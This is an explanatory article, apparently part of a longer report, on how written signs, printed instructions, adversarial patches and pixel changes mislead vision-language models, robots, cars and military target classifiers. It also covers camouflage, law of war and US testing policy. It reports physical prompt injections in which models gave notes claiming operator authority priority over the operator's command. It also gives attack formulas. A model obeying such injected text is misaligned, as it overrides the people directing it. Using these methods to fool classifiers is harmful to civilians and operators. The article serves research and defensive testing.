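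For the small car, Burbano and colleagues took photographs with the car's camera under different conditions and recorded the model's decision for each one. With GPT-4o, the decision was to drive on in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with the sign on the vehicle ahead and 92.50% with it beside the route. With InternVL2.5, the figures were 17.40% without a sign, 54.29% with it on the vehicle and 42.14% with it beside the route. The "over 87%" in press reports is a share of wrong decisions on real photographs, and the paper gives no collision rate.

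The signs for this car and for DriveLM gave driving commands, so they resemble instructions more than false labels. But the model's explanations blur this distinction. GPT-4o's explanation included the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but used the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. In a DriveLM example, the model mistook the sign for a traffic signal, although pedestrians were crossing. A car should obey most signs it sees, so the mistake was to accept this one as genuine and give it more weight than the people on the road.

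### An ordinary car taken for a police car

CloudTrack first uses an open-vocabulary detector to find everything in a general category, such as cars. It then has a vision-language model check whether each candidate fits the user's description. In the test, the user was looking for a particular police department's patrol car. The attacker, who knew this description, put words on an ordinary car that falsely identified it as that department's.

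None of the cars in the test pictures was a police car, and some were light-coloured and looked nothing like patrol cars. GPT-4o correctly rejected all of them without the words, but with the words it accepted the attacker's car in 92% of the design pictures and 91% of the new ones. A simulated rain filter reduced this to about 80%. The sign's appearance mattered much less than in the landing test. Even in plain lettering, the texts that the search had found worked 86.5% of the time on average, while plain lettering reached only 25.5% in the landing test.

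This is a false label in the strict sense. It appears to be the closest published case to a drone choosing a target based on the words written on it, although it involved no military system. The success rate is based on the model's answers about simulated pictures, and no drone followed a car.

The pictures also contained no genuine patrol car, so the test measures whether the system accepts a decoy, but not whether it would choose the decoy over a real patrol car. One example in the paper comes closer because it shows an unmarked police car next to a black sports car. GPT-4o at first rejected both, the police car because it had no markings identifying its department. After the attacker labelled the sports car, GPT-4o accepted it and still rejected the police car.

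The model had some reason to rely on the lettering, since people also use it to tell one department's cars from another's. A model that ignored all writing could not do this task. To catch the false label, the model would have to check whether the rest of the car fits the words, and a decoy of the right make and colour might still pass.

### Orders addressed to the machine

A false label has to fit the user's question, so the attacker must guess the question in advance, but an instruction can work whatever the question is. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues tested printed instructions on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They designed the instructions without using the users' questions. In simulated city streets and homes, the models answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions. The attacks' success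 rates were mostly above 70%, and the highest was 98%. Earlier false-label attacks were much less effective when their designers didn't know the question.

In the simulations, the attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained a certain word from the instruction, so an answer that only reported what the sign said could also count. The instruction also had to be large enough to read. When the object it was printed on shrank from 13% to 3% of the picture, the success rate against GPT-4o in the city simulator fell from 92% to 8%. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the attack had success rates between 80% and 98% against six models on navigation tasks.

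Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, compared instructions with plainer notes. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables, and asked a model to plan a robot arm's actions. The arm did not move. Each picture included one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting. They ran 5,670 trials, using three models, three arrangements of the table, three versions of the command and ten repetitions of each combination.

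The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The greeting never had an effect. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked best, with success rates between 57% and 80% for GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had stated a rule.

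The five notes worded as ordinary workplace labels never worked on any model. This doesn't contradict the results for the household robot, because these labels described where things should go and didn't misname an object. They also lay below the whole row of baskets, so it may have been unclear which basket they referred to.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had processed the operator's command but gave the note priority. Checking the explanation for references to written instructions before the robot moves might therefore catch such attacks, though Samarakoon and colleagues did not test this.

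### Defences and useful signs

They did test three other defences. One told the model to ignore any text in the scene, and another asked the same model in a separate call whether the plan followed the operator's command. The third used text-recognition software to find the writing and cover it up. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
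| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Told to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages don't show that when the command stated a sorting rule, two of the notes still worked on GPT-4o every time, even though the prompt told it to ignore text. Covering the text stopped every attack, but the notes were clearly printed and always in the same place, which makes them easy for software to find. Sorting fruit also requires no reading, and Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences could interfere with tasks that do, such as identifying medicines by their labels.

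Burbano and colleagues tested no defences against their signs, but they explain why two obvious ones would fail outdoors. The first, accepting instructions only from known people, can work for a household device, but a car on a public street may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered. The second, ignoring all writing, would make the car miss that worker's sign.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to useful and misleading text in images. They gave seven models tasks in pictures of homes, such as putting something on a shelf, and added either a misleading instruction or a useful notice, such as a warning that the microwave was out of order. They also ran a version in which the models edited images. Most models could read the text, but it seldom changed their plans. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model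 in the test, often ignored both kinds of text. In the household tasks, most models were more likely to follow a misleading instruction than a useful notice.

To separate useful notices from misleading text, Chang and colleagues split the work among three model calls. The first lists any instructions in the scene, the second decides whether they should affect the task, and the third makes the plan. They report that this preserved more than 95% of useful notices and reduced the success rate of misleading text to about 3%. But with DeepSeek-VL, a small open model, the system followed only 38% of useful notices even with this defence.

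## 2017–2026: deceiving systems that recognise military targets

The search drone that mistook an ordinary car for a police car relied on general-purpose models that can read. There is no public evidence that any weapon in service uses such models. But armed forces use computer vision to find targets, and their opponents are trying to deceive it with paint, tyres and decoys.

### Who or what picks the target

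The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. According to Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *US Department of War uses AI vision in Operation Epic Fury*, the US has used Maven in the conflict in the Middle East. At a think-tank event transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described a targeting process in which staff start from something that may be a threat. Several approvals then establish that it is a valid target, and more organisations review it before anyone acts.

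Moore also gave an example in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters* that suggests what kind of vision model the command had in mind. She described a model that is good at finding a red Toyota but may not be trained to find the white van that the enemy drives the next day. Closed-set detectors fail in this way, whereas an analyst with an open-vocabulary classifier could type "white van" and get a result, though it might be wrong.

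Drones in Ukraine now do more of the image processing on board, partly because jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. The Institute for the Study of War (June 2025) described drones that store an image of a target and follow it, even when it moves. They still relied on people to tell one target from another. Such a drone needs no list of categories, since it only has to find the same patch of the image again.

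Within a year, most strikes with the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, used AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The manufacturer developed this system in-house. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that the AI can recognise the type of target and attack it without an operator. The corps' policy is still that the operator makes the decision.

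A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The operator reportedly selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone attacks it. But Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that in some cases a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. It is unclear whether the software or the operator made the change.

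The Hornet's manufacturer does not appear to have published what kind of model the drone uses. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that military systems learn from large numbers of labelled pictures, which is consistent with a closed-set detector. He also gave a reason to prefer such a detector, saying that a system trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military.

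General-purpose models may still be used for this work. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons, and the government refused any restrictions.

### Making a detector miss an aircraft

The Dutch research institute TNO has studied how to hide military equipment from closed-set detectors. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, computed an adversarial patch to lay on top of parked aircraft. They pasted it onto planes in aerial and satellite pictures, at random rotations and with added noise, and adjusted the pattern to make this quantity small for the detector YOLOv2:

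$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The first term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the second penalises patterns that look like noise. The last is the highest "objectness" score in the picture, which is the detector's confidence that any object is present. The patch makes the detector detect nothing, unlike a typographic attack, which makes a model give an object the wrong name.

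The team measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms, and set the score without a patch at 100%. A computed patch one tenth as wide and one tenth as high as the box around the plane reduced the score to 37.8%, while a patch of random noise the same size reduced it to 94.0%. With patches twice as wide and twice as high, the scores were 5.6% for the computed pattern and 52.3% for noise, so covering part of the plane explains much of the larger patch's effect. Placing the patch beside the plane reduced the score only to 83.3%.

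Adhikari and colleagues measured these effects on edited pictures and had not tried a printed patch on a real aircraft. They also mention earlier work in which a patch made a classifier label a military ship as civilian, which is closer to the effect of a false label.

A person who approves strikes may not catch this kind of deception. In the process that Adhikari and colleagues describe, software searches the footage and passes its detections to an operator, who confirms or rejects them. The operator can reject a false alarm but is never shown a plane that the software misses.

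### Military vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 metres

Four years later, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) tested a pixel change on videos of real military vehicles. The videos came from a public collection that shows seven military vehicles, including a T-72 tank, and two civilian ones. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, at distances of up to 5,000 metres from the cameras, and the team used the footage from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The cameras recorded visible light by day and mid-wave infrared by day and night.

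With full access to a YOLOv3 detector, the team computed one faint pattern to add to every frame. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They computed the pattern using only videos taken at 1,500 metres, then tried it at the other distances. These are the detection scores for daytime infrared, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Distance | No attack | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 |
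| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The pattern reduced the score by 89% on average, and its effect did not weaken with distance. Random noise of the same strength reduced the score by less than 1%. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median across these seven distances is about 90%. Distance did weaken the detector itself, which found little at 4,500 metres even without an attack.

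The pattern had the same strength in every frame, whatever the vehicle's distance, because the team added it after the camera had recorded the scene. A pattern painted on a vehicle would shrink and blur as the vehicle got further away. The test is weaker evidence about viewing angle than about distance, because each vehicle drove in a circle and the videos at 1,500 metres already showed it from all sides.

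Van Lier and colleagues also computed patterns on just two vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, and tested them on the other seven. The average reduction was 97% for infrared by day, 87% for infrared by night and 75% for visible light. When they applied the visible-light pattern to the infrared videos, the reduction was only 7% by day and 2% by night. The daytime infrared pattern worked somewhat better on other kinds of video, with reductions of 39% for infrared by night and 29% for visible light. The team had trained a separate detector for each kind of video, so the change of detector may explain part of the drop.

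To use this attack in war, someone would need a copy of the detector and access to the camera's video stream. Van Lier and colleagues call it a worst case and say it would generally be unlikely to succeed, because military systems have several layers of security. They add that an operator could easily become suspicious if every object suddenly disappeared from the detector's output.

### A tank described as an ambulance

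Pixel changes can also fool language models that take images as input. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), a small open model called Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance after a faint change to the picture's pixels. Addad and Kapusta work for Thales, a French defence and technology company.

The team needed full access to the vision encoder but not to the language model behind it. With $v$ as the encoder, they looked for a changed picture whose embeddings matched those of a different picture, the target:

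$$\min_{I'} \; \| v(I') - v(I_{\text{target}}) \|^2 \quad \text{with every pixel of } I' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of the original}$$

If the encoder turns the tank and the ambulance into nearly the same numbers, the language model cannot tell them apart. The encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models tested, so searching through it alone took much less computation. For Qwen2.5-VL, this search took about 100 seconds, while a search through the whole model had found nothing after 20 minutes.

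The tank is one example. For their measurements, Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures at random and tried to make each model describe the second picture of a pair when shown the first. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched. In the table, ε is the largest change to any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range:

| Model | Target description, ε = 0.05 | Target description, ε = 0.20 | Any different description, ε = 0.05 |
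|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Getting a model to give a chosen description was much harder than disrupting its description. Random pairs make the task difficult, and making a model mistake one vehicle for another may be easier than making it mistake a dog for a lamp. However, the paper reports no comparison with random noise, and an ε of 0.20 lets a pixel change by up to 51 of 255 levels, which people could probably see.

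No one has shown this attack working on a real tank. The team changed image files and did not photograph anything, and it left open whether a change computed for one model would fool another. An attacker would have to get into the camera feed, as in TNO's video test. Writing "ambulance" on the side of a tank would not require that access, but no one appears to have published how often it would work.

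### Attacks on thermal images

Many military cameras record infrared, and researchers have begun to attack vision-language models that interpret such images. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) computed a pattern resembling the temperature differences in turbulent air and added it digitally to 9,720 aerial and satellite images. The images came from general collections and were selected by signs of infrared in their file names and metadata. The pattern changed five CLIP models' scene labels in 48.5% of cases on average, compared with 27.7% to 37.0% for four simpler disturbances, such as stripes and hot or cold rectangles.

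A changed label counts as a success here even if the original label was wrong. The pattern could also change brightness by up to 100 levels out of 255, whereas van Lier and colleagues allowed only 8. In a smaller test, a fixed airflow pattern changed 38.5% of the labels, and optimising it for CLIP raised this to 47.9%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the image heavily, and only about a fifth from the optimisation.

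Su and colleagues then tried the same pattern on six generative models. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at naming the scene fell from 35.2% to 21.8%, but plain hot and cold rectangles had exactly the same effect. The models' ability to list the objects in an image hardly declined, and for most models the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This matters for targeting, where the task is usually to find a vehicle rather than to decide whether the picture shows farmland or an island. Su and colleagues measured these effects but acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate the attack with real heat sources.

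Other teams have designed attacks for physical use. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, computed a patch of curved lines for people to wear in front of infrared cameras, and report that it also worked in real scenes. Their method requires access to the model's internal image features but not its weights. Several of the team belong to the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, kept the outline of an existing logo and optimised the pattern inside it and its placement to mislead models in visible light and infrared at once.

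### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian Tu-95 bombers with car tyres on their wings and fuselage. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the planes from drones, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). The War Zone suspected they were a disguise. Ukraine had recently started using missiles whose infrared seekers compare their images with stored pictures of targets.

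At the CSIS event in 2024, Moore gave planes with tyres on their wings as an example of what "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising. The War Zone took this as confirmation of Russia's motive. A few months earlier, her colleague Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data officer, had more cautiously told DefenseScoop that the "presumed" point was to defeat AI that looks for bombers.

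Tyres on a bomber are a physical disguise, and their effect on weapons is inferred. Moore gave no figures, and there is no public count of missiles that missed a bomber because of the tyres. A missile seeker that compares images may also work quite differently from the neural networks Moore was discussing.

She was mainly interested in how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model takes six months, she said, the enemy can defeat the new model the next day by putting something else on the wings. Central Command therefore wanted tools that would let its own analysts label new pictures and produce a working model within seven days, though laying out tyres takes much less time than that.

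### Striped trucks

Around the start of June 2026, photographs appeared showing Russian military trucks with white stripes painted over their dark green. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes the patterns, which include straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls and cover even the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

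Apparently, nobody computed the stripe pattern to fool a particular model. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures a classifier learned from. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls the underlying weakness brittleness, meaning that a model relies on very specific features and fails when they are missing.

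No one has published a measurement of whether the stripes work, and sources on both sides of the war doubted it. A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media said the paint would not stop Ukraine from burning the trucks. He had an obvious reason to say so, but a pro-war Russian channel, quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026), also thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current drones and said that only using them in practice would show whether they did.

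Whether the stripes fool a drone may depend on the quality of its sensors and algorithms, whether it uses thermal cameras alongside ordinary ones, and whether the paint also hides heat, according to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Newdick adds that the stripes make a truck much more conspicuous to people, so they make sense only where software does the first search.

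Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. The classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and force another round of retraining. He did not say how long retraining would take, and there is no public record of how long it took. The swirling pattern appeared within days of the first zebra stripes, which suggests that painters can keep up with a weekly update. As Newdick points out, nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so a retrained drone could use the stripes to find targets.

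### Decoys

A decoy creates a false target instead of hiding a real one. Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac beside real ones, probably to draw missiles to the outlines. As with the tyres, the purpose and effect are inferred.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, October 2026) argued that armies should design decoys to deceive the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, as well as the enemy commander. In its best-documented example, Russia sends unarmed decoy drones alongside armed ones, and a lens fitted to the decoys makes them look similar to the armed drones on radar. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile can cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

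This shows that decoys can use up expensive missiles, but it is no evidence that they fool image classifiers. Maurin says he is proposing the effect on classifiers and has not observed it. He expects a new decoy to work only briefly, until the other side trains its systems on confirmed examples. He also has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded a company that develops decoys.

### What carries over from CLIP

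None of these field cases is a typographic attack. A false label should have little effect on a closed-set detector like those in TNO's tests, because "truck" is only the name of an output and the detector has not learned to link it to the written word.

RFE/RL suggests that the letter "Z", which Russian forces paint on their vehicles, would be an obvious cue for a system learning to recognise those vehicles. A detector that had learned this cue might give a civilian lorry marked with a "Z" a higher score for being a military truck. This would work only with marks that were common in the training pictures.

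A fixed list of categories also doesn't protect a detector built on a CLIP encoder, as the "trash" attack showed in 2021. It's unclear from public descriptions which kind of encoder systems like the Hornet's use.

Distance is a more practical obstacle. The height of a letter in the image, in pixels, is

$$p = \frac{h \, N}{2 \, d \, \tan(\theta/2)}$$

where h is the letter's real height, d the distance, θ the camera's field of view and N the number of pixels across that field. Suppose a camera has a field of view of 10 degrees and 1,920 pixels across it. A letter half a metre high is then about 27 pixels high at 200 metres, 5 or 6 pixels at 1,000 metres and barely 1 pixel at 4,500 metres. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, letters under 12 pixels had little effect on InstructBLIP. With this camera, a letter reaches 12 pixels at about 460 metres.

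A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers that distance in 15 seconds, so the word would become legible only on the final approach, when the drone has usually already chosen its target. A longer lens would make it legible sooner. If the drone views the target from above, the word would also have to be on the roof.

Thermal cameras record heat rather than reflected light, so attacks that depend on visible texture do not transfer directly to them, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains. Ordinary paint may hardly show if it is at the same temperature as the metal around it. Conversely, Hu and colleagues note that a patch with strong thermal contrast may be inconspicuous to the eye. Letters made from such a material might be legible in a thermal image but easy for a person to overlook, though these infrared studies concern patterns and logo shapes, not words.

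Open-vocabulary and generative models should still tend to follow written words if armed forces adopt them for pictures taken at close range in visible light. Adapting CLIP to detection or to medical images did not remove this tendency, and there is no obvious reason why adapting it to aerial images would. RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP, two of the models that Su and colleagues attacked with their airflow pattern, are adaptations of this kind, but nobody appears to have published a test of how they respond to writing on a vehicle.

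## Judging a target classifier that can read

An armed force that wants to use a model that can read to identify vehicles needs to know how often writing misleads the model, and in which direction. The United States may soon face this question in practice. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national-security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to make the most advanced models, which can usually read, broadly available to their staff.

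### Two opposite mistakes

A false label can make a military object pass as protected, as when someone paints "ambulance" on a tank. It can also make a civilian object look like a target, as when someone writes "missile launcher" on a bus.

The tank's crew has an obvious motive to paint on a false label and plenty of time to do it. If the trick works, the tank survives, and soldiers on the other side may start to distrust real ambulances. The motive for labelling a bus is less obvious, but an army might do it to make the enemy waste missiles or to draw fire away from its own vehicles. The classifier could also make this mistake without an attacker, for instance if a lorry has "tank cleaning" written on its side.

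The two mistakes have very different costs, so a single accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing a classifier.

### What false labels do to the list of targets

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. It flags 95% of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 1% of the civilian ones. With π as the military share of all vehicles, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged vehicles that are military is

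$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.83$$

If someone writes misleading words on 100 of the civilian vehicles and this raises their false-alarm rate by 26 percentage points, the classifier flags 27 of those 100 and 8.5 of the other 850. The last row of the table shows the result if the words are instead on the 50 military vehicles and lower their detection rate by the same 26 points.

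| Case | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading text | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| Text on 100 civilian vehicles | 47.5 | 35.5 | 57% |
| Text on all 50 military vehicles | 34.5 | 9.5 | 78% |

All of these numbers are invented except the 26 points, which is the average accuracy that contrastive models lost to handwritten notes in *SCAM*. Those tests used household objects seen from close up and allowed only two possible answers, so the figure is an illustration, not an estimate for vehicles. The effect on vehicles could be near zero at two kilometres, or much larger if the attacker tested words beforehand.

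Two conclusions from the example don't depend on the 26-point figure. Civilian vehicles usually far outnumber military ones, so even a modest rise in the false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the military share of flagged vehicles would fall from 49% to 21%. The damage also barely shows in the usual summary figures. With text on the civilian vehicles, overall accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 96.2%. With text on the military vehicles, the share of flags that are correct hardly changes, although the classifier misses 15.5 targets instead of 2.5.

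### Markings that the law relies on

A model that couldn't read would avoid both mistakes, but it would also miss markings that exist to prevent attacks. The main rules are in the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 18 obliges each side to try both to make its medical units and vehicles identifiable and to adopt procedures for recognising those that display the red cross or another distinctive emblem. An army that deliberately made its classifier ignore markings would need another way to recognise them.

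According to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol as of April 2010. The United States signed but never ratified it. The 1949 Conventions, which do bind the United States, already protect medical units and restrict the use of the red cross.

Under an annex to the Protocol, the emblem should be visible from as many directions and as far away as possible, particularly from the air. The red part should be painted over black primer so that infrared instruments can pick it out.

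Article 38 of the Protocol bans the use of the United Nations emblem without the organisation's permission, but "PRESS" is not an emblem under the Protocol. Article 79 protects journalists as civilians whatever is written on their vests, and the word only helps an attacker recognise them. The same is true in principle of the red cross, because a hospital is protected even if it is unmarked. So although a classifier can treat a marking as a reason not to attack, it can't treat the lack of one as permission to attack.

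Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting their trust in a legal protection and then betraying it. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the article's examples. The same article expressly allows camouflage and decoys, so tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks are lawful. Painting "school bus" on a rocket launcher and then opening fire from it would probably be perfidy. Misusing the red cross is illegal under Article 38 even if nobody gets hurt.

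The law is less clear when a word deceives only a program. Perfidy requires inviting an adversary's confidence, and lawyers could argue about whose confidence the word won if no person on the other side saw it. Article 38 may not settle the matter either, because the word "ambulance" by itself is not a protected emblem.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be one. In case of doubt, Articles 50 and 52 require them to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, but a flag that is right 57% of the time leaves a great deal of it. It is also hard to argue that checking the picture wasn't feasible if a quick look would have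 exposed a false label.

### The Pentagon's directive and the changes of 2026

American policy is more specific about testing. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Developers must test both kinds until there is sufficient confidence that they work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons with AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and the glossary lists decoys among the possible causes of failure.

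The directive doesn't mention written words, but painting misleading text on a vehicle is among the most practicable countermeasures. A classifier that can read would be hard to defend under this standard if its developers had tested it only on vehicles without such text.

The standard has no numerical threshold. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The central concern is therefore a classifier that mistakes a bus for a launcher. Mistaking a tank for an ambulance matters mainly because it can hinder the mission. Tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which matters when an enemy can repaint its trucks within days.

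Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, even if software identifies possible targets and the operator only confirms them, but they still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

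The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software that runs on a headquarters computer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for counting the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending that summer. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days. These methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn whether the tests include misleading text.

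Congress might put similar requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would keep the directive's review process and its test against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also require records of how a system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. But the office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, and it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version first.

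Military AI projects don't always follow the existing guidance. In October, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten such projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. But without monitoring, a fall from 83% to 57% correct flags could go unnoticed for a long time.

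### Testing the same vehicle with and without words

A useful test changes the writing and keeps everything else the same, as *SCAM* did with its notes. For a vehicle classifier, that means photographing each vehicle from the same position in several versions:

- with a blank panel
- with an unrelated word on the panel
- with an attack word
- with a genuine protective marking, where one would be appropriate

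The difference in results between the blank panel and the attack word measures the word's effect. The unrelated word shows whether any lettering disturbs the model. The genuine marking reveals whether a model passes the rest of the test only because it ignores writing. Testers should report results for civilian and military vehicles separately, since an average over both could hide a dangerous rise in false alarms. They should also repeat the test at several distances and angles.

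The number of vehicles tested also matters. If a classifier flags none of n labelled civilian vehicles, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 vehicles with no errors. Three hundred photographs of the same ten vehicles would be much weaker evidence. The public videos TNO used in its tests show only nine vehicles.

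Choosing the words is the hardest part. If testers think of the same words as the developers who trained the defence, the test will miss the same attacks that the classifier does. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, performed far better against handwritten notes than against misleading text that a model had chosen. A separate team should therefore search for words that fool the classifier, and report those results separately from the results for the fixed list.

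The US standards agency NIST, in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), classes attacks on a trained model's input as evasion attacks and sorts attackers by what they know and can do. Testers could follow this scheme and run the search once by guesswork, once with query access to the model and once with a full copy of it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded related work since 2019. Its GARD programme produced defences against deception and public tools for evaluating them, and its later SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI as an enemy would.

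### Second opinions that share the same weakness

Requiring a second system to agree before anyone acts on a flag is an obvious safeguard. How much it helps depends on whether the two systems make their mistakes on the same vehicles. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1 (1 - p_1) \, p_2 (1 - p_2)}$$

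In the invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 27 of the 100 labelled civilian vehicles. Adding a second classifier with the same error rate, and counting only vehicles that both flag, would leave about 7 wrong flags if their errors were independent, 17 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and all 27 if both made the same mistakes. Two contrastive models trained on similar web captions may be close to the high end of this range, since words and logos found to cause errors in one model often cause them in another.

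Using a different type of sensor is more promising. A painted word should rarely fool a thermal camera, and radar doesn't register paint as writing. TNO's pattern for visible light also had little effect on infrared detection. But an attacker who knows about both sensors can design an attack for both, as Zhang and colleagues did with their logo.

A second sensor with independent errors also helps little if it can't make the distinction that matters. Radar may distinguish a lorry from a tank, but perhaps not an army lorry from the same model in civilian use. A thermal camera might miss a genuine "UN" or "PRESS" marking, so it can't be relied on to prevent a strike on people or vehicles that carry one. And the sensors' errors are no longer independent if developers feed all the data into one network that has learned to rely most on the visible-light image.

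### Comparing a reader with a model that can't read

A third option is to run a text-blind model alongside the reading one. It could be a closed-set detector, or a second copy of the same classifier that receives pictures with the writing blurred. (A CLIP model with its reading heads switched off would be a weaker choice, because some words still get through.) On four vehicles, the two models should ideally answer as follows:

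| Vehicle | Text-blind model | Reading model |
|---|---|---|
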